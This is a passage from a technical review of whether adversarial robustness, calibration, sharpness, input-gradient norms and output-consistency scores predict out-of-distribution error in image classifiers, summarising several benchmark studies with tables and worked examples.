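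Weak attacks can change how networks rank when their ID errors are nearly equal, as on SVIRO. Suppose two networks misclassify 2.0% and 2.1% of the clean images, and a tiny attack causes the first to misclassify another 0.3% and the second another 0.1%. Their adversarial errors are then 2.3% and 2.2%, so the second network now has the lower error. The 172-pair result is therefore evidence about sensitivity to very small changes, and it may not hold for the stronger attacks that robustness researchers normally use.

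### Stronger attacks on 326 ImageNet models

Hesse and colleagues used stronger attacks on 326 publicly available models, which they compared on nine qualities:

| Quality | How they measured it |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | share of ImageNet images classified correctly |
| Adversarial robustness | accuracy under two attacks, divided by clean accuracy |
| Corruption robustness | accuracy on ImageNet-C, divided by clean accuracy |
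| OOD robustness | accuracy on five OOD datasets, divided by clean accuracy |
| Calibration error | ECE combined with a version that uses adaptive bins |
| Class balance | how little accuracy and confidence vary between classes |
| Object focus | how little accuracy depends on the background |
| Shape bias | how often the model goes by shape when shape and texture conflict |
| Size | number of parameters |

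One attack takes a single step that changes each colour value by up to 8 levels out of 255, and the other repeats the step ten times. Robustness to attack and OOD robustness are both measured as fractions of clean accuracy, so the correlation between them is closer to an adjusted correlation than to a raw one.

Across all 326 models, Hesse and colleagues found no significant rank correlation between adversarial robustness and either OOD robustness ($p=0.15$) or corruption robustness ($p=0.84$). With this many models, these $p$-values correspond to correlations with magnitudes of only about 0.08 and 0.01, and even a correlation as weak as 0.11 would have been significant. However, many of the models belong to the same families, so the effective sample is smaller than 326.

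Accuracy correlated positively with both adversarial and OOD robustness. Larger models and models with a stronger shape bias also tended to have higher OOD robustness. Object focus correlated strongly with every other quality except calibration error. Apart from calibration and size, most of the qualities tended to improve together.

Calibration error was significantly correlated with OOD robustness, class balance and shape bias. Vision-language models may account for all three correlations, because they have extreme values on these measures. Compared with standard versions of the same networks, 24 vision-language models had higher average calibration error (0.034 vs. 0.004), OOD robustness (1.00 vs. 0.56), class balance (0.90 vs. 0.79) and shape bias (0.56 vs. 0.35). The correlations are therefore weak evidence that calibration can rank ordinary classifiers.

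The relation between calibration and accuracy is also unclear. Hesse and colleagues report a significant negative correlation between accuracy and calibration error, but elsewhere leave accuracy out of their list of significant correlations. More accurate models tended to have higher calibration error among convolutional networks and lower calibration error among transformers, but neither relation was statistically significant.

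### Why the correlation disappears

Hesse and colleagues also compared groups of similar models that differ in training or design. Adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images, slightly raised average OOD robustness. That may seem to conflict with the near-zero correlation across all models, but other changes had different effects:

| Change | Models per group | Adversarial robustness | OOD robustness |
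|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 11 | 0.12 → 0.52 | 0.60 → 0.63 |
| Self-supervised pretraining, then full fine-tuning | 25 | 0.16 → 0.24 | 0.58 → 0.73 |
| Transformer instead of convolutional network | 46 | 0.11 → 0.20 | 0.54 → 0.62 |
| Training recipe A1 | 19 | 0.12 → 0.47 | 0.52 → 0.31 |
| Larger version of ImageNet, transformers only | 16 | 0.21 → 0.17 | 0.61 → 0.69 |
| Vision-language model | 24 | 0.18 → 0.10 | 0.56 → 1.00 |

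A1 is a long training recipe that combines image augmentation with a multi-label loss and an advanced optimiser. It raised adversarial robustness almost as much as adversarial training did, but OOD robustness fell sharply. Vision-language models had less adversarial robustness and far more OOD robustness. When a collection contains all these kinds of models, the opposite trends can cancel out. A near-zero correlation therefore shows only that adversarial robustness is a poor way to rank a mixed collection, not that adversarial training is useless.

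Adversarial robustness correlated negatively with both OOD and corruption robustness among convolutional networks, but positively with both among transformers. The negative correlation appeared only for convolutional networks trained on the standard ImageNet, not for those trained on the larger version. Training with A1 or its two shorter variants may explain part of this, since many of the networks trained that way are convolutional.

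Hesse and colleagues reproduced an earlier study's finding of positive correlations when they used a smaller set of models, similar to that study's. Adversarial robustness had a correlation of 0.69 with OOD robustness and 0.65 with corruption robustness. The set ranged from VGG networks, an early design, to recent convolutional networks and transformers. Newer designs may have improved all three kinds of robustness, which would produce a correlation even if adversarial robustness did not itself improve OOD accuracy.

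The benefit of adversarial training is uncertain. Hesse and colleagues list it as improving OOD robustness, but the rise from 0.60 to 0.63 comes from only 11 pairs of models and was not statistically significant. Average clean accuracy fell from 82% to 74%. Multiplying clean accuracy by OOD robustness, the share of that accuracy kept on OOD data, gives an OOD accuracy of about 49% for the ordinary models and 47% for the adversarially trained ones. These products of averages are approximate, but they suggest that the adversarially trained models made slightly more OOD mistakes. Taori and colleagues saw a similar pattern on video frames.

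The high adversarial robustness of the A1 models also needs caution. Hesse and colleagues repeated their tests with AutoAttack, the set of four attacks that Croce and Hein developed to expose weak defences:

| Models | Original attacks | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary models in the A1 comparison | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| A1 models | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| Adversarially trained models | 0.52 | 0.68 |

Under AutoAttack, the A1 models lost nearly all of their apparent advantage. The original attacks had probably missed many of the harmful changes, so the score of 0.47 reflected the weakness of the attacks more than the robustness of the models. The adversarially trained models scored higher under AutoAttack than under the original attacks, which suggests that the two tests did not allow changes of the same size. The A1 models' corruption robustness was also oddly low, at 0.06 compared with 0.50 for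 the ordinary versions, even though clean accuracy was about the same. A drop that large should be checked independently before anyone draws strong conclusions from it.

AutoAttack makes models without adversarial training hard to rank, because it reduced almost all of them to an accuracy below 10%. Average adversarial robustness over the whole collection fell from 0.20 to 0.04 with AutoAttack. The two versions of the metric had a rank correlation of only 0.64, but the significant correlations between qualities led to the same conclusions with either one. The choice of attack therefore doesn't seem to explain the lack of a link with OOD robustness.

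### Predicting robustness to attack on new data

A team that expects attacks after deployment needs to predict adversarial error on OOD data. Li and colleagues studied this with 706 models designed to resist attack. Their OOD data include natural shifts, such as CIFAR-10.2 and ObjectNet, and the 15 standard corruptions. They attacked these images with the same kind of attack used in each model's training. They also tested the models on ID images with six attacks not used in training, some of which shift colours or bend the image instead of making small changes to pixel values.

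Here robustness means the share of images that a model still classifies correctly under attack. ID robustness had a strong linear relation with OOD robustness on many shifts, much as ID accuracy has with OOD accuracy. Li and colleagues list detailed results for 20 CIFAR-10 models, from which one can calculate rank correlations:

| ID measurement | OOD measurement | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
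| Accuracy | accuracy on shifted images | 0.99 |
| Robustness | accuracy on shifted images | 0.88 |
| Robustness | robustness on shifted images | 0.96 |
| Accuracy | robustness on shifted images | 0.84 |
| Robustness | robustness to unfamiliar attacks | 0.73 |

Each measurement predicts its own OOD version best. ID robustness also looks like a good predictor of ordinary OOD accuracy, but its correlation with ID accuracy is also 0.88. After controlling for ID accuracy, the partial correlation between ID robustness and ordinary OOD accuracy is about 0.04. This agrees with the 172-pair result, and here the attacks were of normal strength for robustness research. However, the 20 models are a small selection that includes the ten most robust, and half of the shifted-image score comes from corruptions. The partial correlation is also imprecise because ID accuracy leaves little of the ranking unexplained.

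The prediction concerns how the models rank, because robustness itself fell sharply. On shifted images it dropped by an average of 18 to 27 percentage points, depending on the dataset and type of attack. Averaged over shifted images and unfamiliar attacks, the robustness of the most robust of the 20 models fell from 70.7% to 40.1%, while that of the least robust fell from 43.3% to 25.0%. The most robust model lost more percentage points but stayed ahead, and both kept a little under 60% of their original robustness.

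Some models departed far from the trend. One trained with the HAT method ranked 22nd in ID robustness but 57th in OOD robustness. Its robustness fell by 46 points on images with Gaussian noise, compared with an average fall of 9 points. Another, trained with the HE method, rose from 70th to third because it withstood unfamiliar attacks unusually well. Li and colleagues found that robustness to attacks that limit the size of pixel changes poorly predicted robustness to other kinds, such as shifts in colour. A team concerned about several kinds of attack therefore has to test each kind separately.

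## Does calibration or likelihood add information?

ECE on ID data does not reliably predict OOD error, and NLL adds little or no information beyond ID error. In the 172-pair comparison, low ECE went with low OOD error on some tasks and with high OOD error on others. There is also reason to doubt ECE in principle, because anyone can change a network's ECE and NLL without changing any of its predicted classes.

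### The same predictions with different confidence

A classifier network computes a score for each class, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues suggested as a way to improve calibration, first divides all the logits by one positive number $T$, the temperature:

$$p_T(k \mid x) = \frac{\exp(z_k(x)/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j(x)/T)}.$$

Here $z_k(x)$ is the logit of class $k$ for image $x$. A temperature above 1 lowers the network's confidence, and one below 1 raises it. Practitioners usually choose the $T$ that minimises NLL on labelled ID data kept out of training. The class with the largest logit is the most probable at every $T$, so the network's predicted labels and error stay the same on every dataset, including OOD data, while its ECE and NLL change.

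Consider two invented models, R and S, each tested on 200 ID images from two classes:

| Model | Images | Confidence | Share correct | Confidence after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 100 | 0.988 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| R | 100 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| S | 100 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| S | 100 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.75 |

The temperature that minimises NLL is 2 for R and 1 for S, so scaling leaves S unchanged. With two classes, a temperature of 2 replaces the odds with their square root. Odds of 81 to 1 (a confidence of 0.988) become 9 to 1 (0.90), and odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1 (0.75).

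| Model | Error | ECE before | ECE after | NLL before | NLL after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 17.5% | 0.119 | 0 | 0.553 | 0.444 |
| S | 16% | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.444 | 0.444 |

S has a lower ECE than R before scaling but a higher one afterwards. Scaling doesn't change which of them makes fewer mistakes on sketches, so at most one of the two ECE rankings can match the ranking by OOD error.

The same reversal happens with real networks. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network, with a vision transformer on ImageNet. ConvNeXt was more accurate (86.2% against 81.8%) but had a much higher ECE (0.094 against 0.038). After temperature scaling, ConvNeXt had the lower ECE (0.016 against 0.021).

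ECE and OOD error may still be correlated among networks trained in certain ways, because training determines both how confident a network is and how well it handles new data. But such a correlation depends on the collection of models, and it may vanish or reverse in another.

The answer also depends on whether one measures ECE before or after scaling. Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A Benchmark Study on Calibration*, measured both for 6,466 small convolutional architectures trained on CIFAR-10. The Kendall rank correlation between the two measurements was nearly zero, meaning that they put about as many pairs of models in the same order as in opposite orders.

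### The 172-pair result

In the comparison by Wenzel and colleagues, networks with lower ID error also tended to be better calibrated on ID data, as measured by ECE. But ID ECE predicted neither OOD error nor OOD NLL, and it was the worst of the metrics at predicting its own OOD value. A network whose confidence is reliable on photographs may therefore be badly overconfident on sketches. Wenzel and colleagues point out that this is a problem for the many production systems that developers calibrate only on ID data.

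ECE on corrupted images predicted OOD ECE better, probably because corruption lowers accuracy and so shows whether confidence falls with it. A team that needs trustworthy confidence values on new data has some reason to measure ECE on corrupted images, though doing so won't help it find the network with the lowest OOD error.

The average over tasks hides the opposite correlations mentioned earlier. Good ID calibration correlated strongly with low OOD error on Terra Incognita but with high OOD error on FMoW, and a team could not have predicted from the ID data which to expect.

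Differences in training length might explain the negative link on FMoW. Wenzel and colleagues fine-tuned networks for either 10 or 100 epochs (passes through the training data). Longer training can make a network both more accurate and more overconfident, which would also explain what Guo and colleagues saw on CIFAR-100. If that happened on FMoW, the better calibrated networks would often have been undertrained. The negative link may not extend to other satellite images, because FMoW provides only one dataset pair.

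ID NLL predicted OOD error less well than ID error did, and it added little or no information after adjustment for ID error. Judging from Models R and S, the reason may be that part of a network's NLL depends on its overall level of confidence, which temperature scaling can change without changing any predicted class. Much of the rest reflects how often the network is right, which ID error measures more directly. In the factor analysis, NLL and classification error depended mainly on the same factor, which fits this explanation.

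### Calibration on several training domains

*On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* argues for calibration on several domains at once. If a model assigns some patients a 90% probability of illness, but 85% of them are ill in one hospital and 95% in another, it probably relies on something whose relation to illness varies between hospitals.

The paper proves that, for linear classifiers, calibration on enough domains rules this out. In its model, a patient's X-ray has stable features, such as signs of infection, which relate to the illness the same way everywhere. The X-ray also has spurious features, such as marks that technicians put on the image, whose relation to the illness differs between hospitals. All features are normally distributed among ill patients and among healthy ones. A linear classifier computes a score $t$, which is a weighted sum of the features, and converts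 it into a probability of illness.

In hospital $i$, let $m_i$ be the average score of ill patients minus that of healthy ones, and let $v_i$ be the variance of the scores within each group. If the two groups are equally common and their average scores are $m_i/2$ and $-m_i/2$, then

$$\log\frac{P(\text{ill}\mid t)}{P(\text{healthy}\mid t)} = \frac{m_i}{v_i}\,t.$$

The classifier assigns the same probability to a given score in every hospital, so it can be calibrated in all of them only if $m_i/v_i$ is the same in each.

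Suppose a classifier uses one stable and one spurious feature, which are independent within each group and each have variance 1. The stable feature's mean differs by 2 between ill and healthy patients in both hospitals. The spurious feature's mean differs by 2 in the first hospital and by 1 in the second. If the classifier adds the two features, $m_i/v_i$ is $4/2 = 2$ in the first hospital and $3/2 = 1.5$ in the second. A score of 1 then means an 88% chance of illness in the first hospital but 82% in the second, so no single conversion from scores to probabilities is right in both. If the classifier ignores the spurious feature, the ratio is 2 in both hospitals, and the classifier can be calibrated in both.

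Each further hospital adds another condition on the weights. According to the theorem, a linear classifier with $d$ spurious features that is calibrated on more than $2d$ training domains must give every spurious feature a weight of zero, apart from exceptional coincidences between the domains. The classifier then stays calibrated in new hospitals. But a photograph could have thousands of spurious features, and few collections have that many domains. The theorem also assumes unlimited data, and the paper presents it more as motivation than as a full justification for using the method on real networks.

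The clearest experimental support comes from Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in red or green. Colour helps to predict the digit's class in the training data, but the relation is reversed in the OOD data. Across 300 models, ECE averaged over the training domains had a correlation of −0.92 with OOD accuracy. The test is very favourable because the dataset contains a single strong spurious feature, the kind of problem that the theorem describes. A third of the models were trained to be calibrated on every training domain, which may have strengthened the correlation.

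The paper also tested whether improving calibration lowers OOD error on more realistic data. One method, CLOvE, fine-tunes the top layers of a network with a penalty for miscalibration on each training domain. Another applies isotonic regression, which replaces the network's output with a non-decreasing function of it. The "robust" version chooses the function with the lowest error on the worst training domain.

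| OOD test | Ordinary training | Robust isotonic regression | CLOvE |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW, accuracy in the worst unseen region | 32.6% | 37.2% | 44.2% |
| Camelyon17, accuracy in an unseen hospital | 66.7% | 71.2% | 75.8% |

The improvement on FMoW is large compared with the variation between runs. The gain on Camelyon17 is uncertain because the accuracy of the ordinary networks had a standard deviation of 14.4 points over only four runs. CLOvE also raised accuracy from 63.7% to 80.4% on CivilComments, a collection of online comments where the shift was in the mix of demographic groups. This suggests that the method isn't limited to images.

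Isotonic regression can lower error where temperature scaling can't, because it can move the point at which the prediction switches between classes. CLOvE's success as a training method does not show that ECE is a good way to choose between networks trained without it, because CLOvE changes the features a network uses, which could itself improve OOD accuracy.

Wenzel and colleagues tested whether calibration on several datasets predicts OOD error. For each dataset pair, they averaged a network's ECE over the task's other OOD datasets and compared this average with the network's error on the target. Low average ECE went with low OOD error on Office-Home but with high OOD error on DomainNet, though both tasks involve changes of visual style. Calibration on several domains therefore doesn't generally indicate low OOD error. This result doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns calibration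 on the training domains, because each of these networks was fine-tuned on only one dataset.

### Accuracy and calibration across model families

Work before the 172-pair comparison gave some reason to expect good calibration to carry over to new data. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) evaluated 180 ImageNet models from 16 families. Earlier studies had suggested that more accurate networks tended to be worse calibrated, but some of the newest families, including vision transformers, were both accurate and well calibrated.

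Within most families, larger models had lower error but slightly higher ECE on ImageNet. Under strong corruption, larger models tended to have both lower error and lower ECE. Accuracy and calibration were also strongly correlated on natural OOD data. If no other model was both more accurate and better calibrated than a given model on ImageNet, the same was usually true on the OOD datasets. Minderer and colleagues concluded that it is reasonable to hope that good ID calibration will carry over to unanticipated shifts.

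Minderer and colleagues looked mainly at differences between families of ImageNet models, while the 172-pair comparison ranked individual fine-tuned networks on many tasks. A family can be better calibrated on average even if ECE doesn't help much in choosing among its fine-tuned members for a particular shift. Minderer and colleagues also didn't test whether ID ECE predicts the part of OOD error that ID error doesn't explain.

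It did ask which model to choose when one is more accurate and another is better calibrated. In one comparison, the more accurate model's error was 8 points lower, while the other's ECE was 0.009 lower. The researchers let both models decline to answer when their confidence was low, with a fixed penalty for each refusal. The more accurate model had the lower total penalty at refusal rates of up to 70%, so its accuracy outweighed the other's small calibration advantage in this setting. The same held for pairs from the other families they examined.

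### How the number of bins affects ECE

The link between ECE and error can also depend on how researchers compute ECE. When a bin contains few images, its accuracy differs from its confidence by chance, and these differences don't cancel because ECE takes their absolute values. Suppose two models are perfectly calibrated, one always reports a confidence of 0.9 and the other 0.6, and each bin has 100 images. Chance alone gives the first an average measured ECE of about 0.024 and the second about 0.039, so the more accurate model seems better calibrated.

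This bias grows with the number of bins, but too few bins can hide real calibration errors. Minderer and colleagues found that ECE varied almost linearly with error among temperature-scaled versions of a ResNet-based model, but whether it rose or fell with error depended on the number of bins. With many bins, ECE may seem to predict OOD error only because it partly measures accuracy.

Wenzel and colleagues used 10 bins, which limits the bias from small samples. The number of bins matters even more after temperature scaling, when the remaining calibration errors are small. In the networks Tao and colleagues studied, ECE with 100 bins after scaling was almost unrelated to ECE with 500.

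### A benchmark of 117,702 networks

Tao and colleagues also asked whether well-calibrated networks are more robust. Their collection contains 39,234 convolutional architectures, each trained on three datasets. For the 6,466 of these that differ in how their layers are arranged, they compared ECE on CIFAR-10 with accuracy under attack and on corrupted images.

Among the 1,000 most accurate architectures, all of these robustness measures were strongly correlated with ECE. Among the top 4,000, most measures, including accuracy on images with artificial snow, were no longer correlated with it, but accuracy under projected gradient descent remained highly correlated.

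This correlation was strongest among the best networks, even though a narrower range of accuracy usually weakens correlations. The weaker networks probably include some that never learned enough to become overconfident. Like the calibrated random guesser, such a network can have a low ECE and still do badly on corrupted images, so including these networks would weaken the correlation.

Plain accuracy was likewise highly correlated with ECE among the top 1,000 networks but not in the larger group. The link between ECE and robustness among the best networks could therefore come entirely from accuracy, which the comparison doesn't adjust for. The comparison also covers attacks and corruptions but no natural shift. The result justifies testing ECE further within groups of accurate, similarly trained networks, but it doesn't establish that ECE helps to choose between them.

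A low ECE on one dataset is also weak evidence of good calibration on another. When Tao and colleagues trained the same architectures on different datasets, ECE on CIFAR-10 had little correlation with ECE on CIFAR-100. It had no correlation with ECE on a version of ImageNet with very small images, and among the top 1,000 architectures the correlation was negative. A team therefore can't assume that an architecture known for good calibration will be well calibrated after training on the team's own data.

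### Underconfident newer models

The trend that Minderer and colleagues described did not continue in all newer models. Hekler and colleagues compared three older ImageNet models with three newer ones (ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT). The newer models were more accurate but had higher ECE, because they were underconfident. Six models are too few to establish a general trend, but they show that more accurate models don't always have lower ECE.

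Their calibration also changed differently under a shift. From ImageNet to ImageNet-V2, accuracy fell in both groups, but the ECE of the older models rose by between 0.016 and 0.051, while that of the newer ones fell by between 0.022 and 0.037. A model can make more mistakes and still become better calibrated. For example, if a hypothetical model's accuracy falls from 86% to 75% and its average confidence falls from 77% to 70%, the gap between them shrinks from 9 points to 5.

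Choosing the model with the lowest ID ECE would probably have been a mistake on ImageNet-V2. Miller and colleagues found that accuracy there closely follows ImageNet accuracy, so the newer models, which make fewer errors on ImageNet, should also make fewer on ImageNet-V2 despite their higher ID ECE.

Temperature scaling on ID data removes much of the underconfidence, but it can worsen calibration after a severe shift. For EVA, scaling raised ECE by 0.034 on images at the highest corruption level, because the original underconfidence had partly offset the overconfidence that the corruption caused.

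The pattern changed again when Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned ImageNet models on medical images. Across four medical datasets, the convolutional networks were more accurate and better calibrated than the transformers. On corrupted skin images, ECE rose with error for all four architectures, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. Hekler and colleagues therefore attribute the unusual behaviour on ImageNet to training, particularly pretraining on huge numbers of similar images, rather than to the architectures.

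## Do other measures taken from the training distribution beat accuracy?

No other measure taken from the training distribution has clearly beaten accuracy, though some have come close and a few may add information to it. In a 2026 study of small networks on altered CIFAR-10 images, selecting networks by either of two measures of sensitivity to small changes gave slightly better results than selecting by validation accuracy, but the difference could be due to chance. The most promising results, from a score that compares a model's outputs on pairs of images, appear in a single preprint from September 2026.

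### What the measures capture

Sharpness is the amount by which a network's loss rises when its weights change slightly. Let $L_b(\theta)$ be the loss on batch $b$ of training images for a network with weights $\theta$, and let $g_b$ be the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights. A common version moves the weights a fixed distance $r$ in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and averages the rise over $B$ batches:

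$$\mathrm{Sharpness} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\left[L_b\!\left(\theta + r\,\frac{g_b}{\|g_b\|}\right) - L_b(\theta)\right].$$

A network with low sharpness lies in a flat region, where many nearby settings of the weights do almost equally well. New data change how the loss depends on the weights, but the hope is that weights in a wide, flat region will still have a low loss.

However, sharpness also depends on the scale of the weights. Many networks use units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged. If one multiplies the weights and biases leading into a layer of such units by 10 and divides the weights leading out of it by 10, every output stays the same, but a step of length $r$ has a different effect. Several variants try to adjust for scale. One adds random noise $\Delta_k$ to the weights, in proportion to the spread of each group of weights. It takes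 the largest rise in loss over several draws and multiplies it by the typical distance that the $d$ weights moved from their starting values $\theta_0$:

$$\max_k\,\bigl[L(\theta+\Delta_k)-L(\theta)\bigr]\times\frac{\|\theta-\theta_0\|}{\sqrt d}.$$

The input-gradient norm concerns small changes to the image instead of the weights. In its simplest form it is

$$\mathrm{InputGrad} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl\|\nabla_x L(x_i,y_i;\theta)\bigr\|.$$

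A very small change $\delta$ to an image can raise the loss by at most about $\|\delta\|$ times the norm of the loss gradient with respect to that image. The gradient norm is therefore closely related to adversarial error, but it takes less compute because it needs one backward pass per image instead of a search for an adversarial example.

The size of the input gradient also depends on the network's confidence. Suppose a two-class network gives the correct class a probability of 0.99. Dividing its logits by a temperature of 2 lowers this probability to 0.91 and makes the input gradient 4.6 times as large, without changing the predicted class. A small gradient can therefore mean that the network is stable, or only that it is very confident about its training images.

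Output consistency measures how closely a model's outputs agree on images that should get the same answer, such as two X-rays of one patient. A model that gives the same output for every image is perfectly consistent but useless, so a good score must also reflect whether outputs differ between unrelated images.

### An early test on 12,000 networks

Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab (2021), in *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*, tested many such measures under distribution shift. They trained about 12,000 networks on PACS, VLCS and RotatedMNIST, a set of handwritten digits rotated by different angles. They trained each network on pooled data from several domains and tested it on a domain left out of training. For every combination of training domains, they tried 100 random choices of settings such as learning rate and batch size.

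One of their measures was the entropy of the model's predictions,

$$H(x) = -\sum_k p(k\mid x)\log p(k\mid x),$$

which is 0 when the model is certain and highest when it gives every class the same probability. Another was the norm of the Jacobian, which resembles the input-gradient norm but uses the gradients of the model's outputs instead of its loss. The last column below gives the rank correlation for predictions that combine the measure with ID error, using one formula for all datasets.

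| Measure | Images it needs | Correlation with OOD error | Combined with ID error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID error | labelled ID | 0.712 | – |
| Entropy on ID images | ID | 0.598 | 0.712 |
| Jacobian norm | ID or unlabelled OOD | 0.420 | 0.762 |
| Sharpness | ID | 0.117 | 0.710 |
| Entropy on OOD images | unlabelled OOD | 0.734 | 0.777 |

Only entropy on OOD images had a higher correlation than ID error, and measuring it requires OOD images. Its lead came entirely from the rotated digits, where its correlation was 0.853, compared with 0.744 for ID error. ID error had the higher correlation on PACS and VLCS.

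Vedantam and colleagues offer a plausible reason for the lead. Networks trained on digits turned by 30 to 75 degrees do better on digits turned by 15 degrees than on upright ones. Their entropy is also lower at 15 degrees, but their ID error is the same for both tests. Entropy therefore helped to tell an easy shift from a hard one, which doesn't help a team choose between networks for a single shift.

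Entropy on ID images seems to have predicted OOD error mainly because it correlates with ID error. On the rotated digits the two had a rank correlation of 0.857, and adding entropy to ID error did not improve the predictions. The Jacobian norm seemed to add information beyond ID error, but it was unreliable. Its correlation with OOD error was 0.83 on the rotated digits and about zero on PACS and VLCS. The researchers also reported the variant of each kind of measure with the highest correlation, which favours these measures in the comparison with ID error.

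The study began as a test of a well-known bound on OOD error:

$$\text{OOD error} \le \text{ID error} + \text{distance} + \lambda.$$

The distance reflects how easily a classifier can use the network's internal features to tell the two domains apart, and $\lambda$ is the lowest combined error that one classifier could reach on both domains. Estimating $\lambda$ requires OOD labels. Without $\lambda$, the best version of the bound had a correlation of only 0.152 with OOD error. A large distance need not mean many mistakes, because photographs and sketches are easy to tell apart even for a network that recognises dogs in both.

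### Small networks on altered CIFAR-10 images

Nakai and colleagues ran a similar test of 40 measures in 2026, using three small convolutional networks: a three-layer network, a 32-layer residual network (ResNetV2-32) and an older design, Network in Network. They trained each on CIFAR-10 many times, varying the optimiser, learning rate, batch size, weight decay and other settings. The shifted datasets were CIFAR-10-C, which applies standard corruptions to the images, and CIFAR-10-P, which turns each image into a sequence of slightly altered frames. They computed the measures without using any shifted images or clean test images.

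Most of the analysis predicts the gap between accuracy on the training images and accuracy on the shifted images. To score a measure, Nakai and colleagues used the granulated Kendall score. For a group of $n_s$ runs with measure values $\mu_i$ and gaps $g_i$, Kendall's rank correlation is

$$\tau_s = \frac{2}{n_s(n_s-1)}\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{sign}(\mu_i-\mu_j)\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i-g_j).$$

A pair of runs adds 1 to the sum if the measure and the gap put it in the same order, −1 if they put it in opposite orders, and 0 if there is a tie. The granulated score computes $\tau_s$ only within groups of runs that differ in a single setting, then averages over the set $\mathcal S$ of such groups:

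$$\Psi = \frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{s\in\mathcal S}\tau_s.$$

Four invented runs show why this matters.

| Learning rate | Weight decay | Measure | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | off | 1 | 12 |
| low | on | 2 | 10 |
| high | off | 5 | 22 |
| high | on | 6 | 20 |

Kendall's correlation over all six pairs is 0.33. The granulated score is 0 because the measure correctly orders both pairs that differ only in learning rate but incorrectly orders both pairs that differ only in weight decay. A team that had already fixed its learning rate would therefore do better to choose the weight decay that the measure ranks worse.

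The next table gives granulated scores averaged over the three architectures. The ID gap is training accuracy minus accuracy on clean test images.

| Measure | ID gap | CIFAR-10-C gap | CIFAR-10-P gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness, magnitude variant | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Sharpness | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Input-gradient norm | −0.03 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| ECE | −0.02 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Cross-entropy on training images | −0.10 | 0.08 | 0.13 |

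The input-gradient norm and ECE barely predicted the ID gap but predicted the shifted gaps somewhat better. A measure that fails on ID data may therefore still be worth testing under a shift. But all the scores are low. Without ties, a score of 0.21 means that the measure orders about 60% of the pairs correctly, compared with 50% by chance.

The scores also varied by architecture and training setting. On CIFAR-10-C, ECE and four related calibration measures scored an average of 0.355 for Network in Network, but only 0.044 for the three-layer network and 0.092 for the residual network. For Network in Network, many measures did no better than chance on runs that differed in learning rate, one of the settings teams tune most often. They were more reliable on runs that differed in weight decay.

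### Which measure chose the best run?

Since the granulated scores leave out validation accuracy, they can't show whether a team should replace it. Nakai and colleagues therefore let each measure choose one run from each of 26 candidate sets. All runs in a set shared an architecture, a sweep of training settings and a type of shifted data. If $y$ is the gap, the normalized regret of a choice is

$$\bar R = \frac{y_{\text{chosen}}-y_{\text{best}}}{y_{\text{worst}}-y_{\text{best}}}.$$

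Normalized regret is 0 for the best choice in a set and 1 for the worst. If the gaps in a set range from 20 to 40 points and the chosen run has a gap of 23, the normalized regret is 0.15.

| Choice by | Mean normalized regret | 95% interval | Choices among the best 20% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness, magnitude variant | 0.132 | 0.084 to 0.188 | 58% |
| Input-gradient norm | 0.135 | 0.088 to 0.189 | 65% |
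| Sharpness | 0.144 | 0.097 to 0.196 | 62% |
| Validation accuracy | 0.178 | 0.111 to 0.255 | 58% |
| Cross-entropy on training images | 0.195 | 0.122 to 0.275 | 50% |
| ECE | 0.206 | 0.138 to 0.283 | 42% |
| Random choice | 0.394 | 0.360 to 0.426 | 20% |
| Validation loss | 0.435 | 0.302 to 0.573 | 23% |

The three best measures had slightly lower regret than validation accuracy, but the intervals overlap widely. The intervals may also be too narrow, because the calculation treats the candidate sets as independent even though many share trained runs. The top three were picked from 40 measures, so some of their advantage is probably luck. All these measures except validation loss were clearly better than a random choice.

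The target is also a limitation, because a model with a small gap can still have low accuracy on shifted images. This is less of a problem for the regrets above, which cover only runs that passed the filter described earlier, a training cross-entropy of at most 0.01. When a model misclassifies an image, it gives the correct class a probability of at most 0.5, which adds at least 0.69 to the total cross-entropy. An average of 0.01 therefore allows a training error of at most about 1.4%. If cross-entropy and training accuracy cover the same images, the gap in these runs is within about 1.4 points of the error on shifted images.

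Some findings, including one about ECE, depend on this after-the-fact filter. When Nakai and colleagues removed the part of ECE that training cross-entropy and training error explain, its regret rose from 0.206 to 0.307, so most of its value seemed to come from how closely the network fitted the training data. Without the filter, the comparison between adjusted ECE and the simpler baselines reversed. They conclude that calibration had no stable advantage in their data.

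The drop may occur because they computed ECE on the training images, which the eligible networks classify almost perfectly. When accuracy is close to 100%, ECE is roughly one minus the average confidence, and so is cross-entropy when the model gives the correct class a probability near 1. The two are then nearly equal, so removing cross-entropy leaves little of ECE. This ECE also differs from the usual one, which is computed on held-out ID images.

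Corrupted images are a favourable test for the input-gradient norm, because many corruptions are small changes to pixels. In the main correlation analysis, the CIFAR-10-P data included only sequences with Gaussian noise. The study includes no natural shifts or transformers, so it doesn't show whether sharpness would help the team with the sketches.

### Comparing outputs on pairs of images

Mahbub and Biswas tested output consistency on natural shifts with STAMP, the score that served earlier as an example of partial correlation. Let $f(x)$ be the list of probabilities that a model gives for image $x$. The score uses $N$ related pairs $(a_i, b_i)$ and $N$ unrelated pairs $(c_i, d_i)$:

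$$\mathrm{STAMP} = 1-\frac{\sum_{i}\|f(a_i)-f(b_i)\|^2}{\sum_{i}\|f(c_i)-f(d_i)\|^2}.$$

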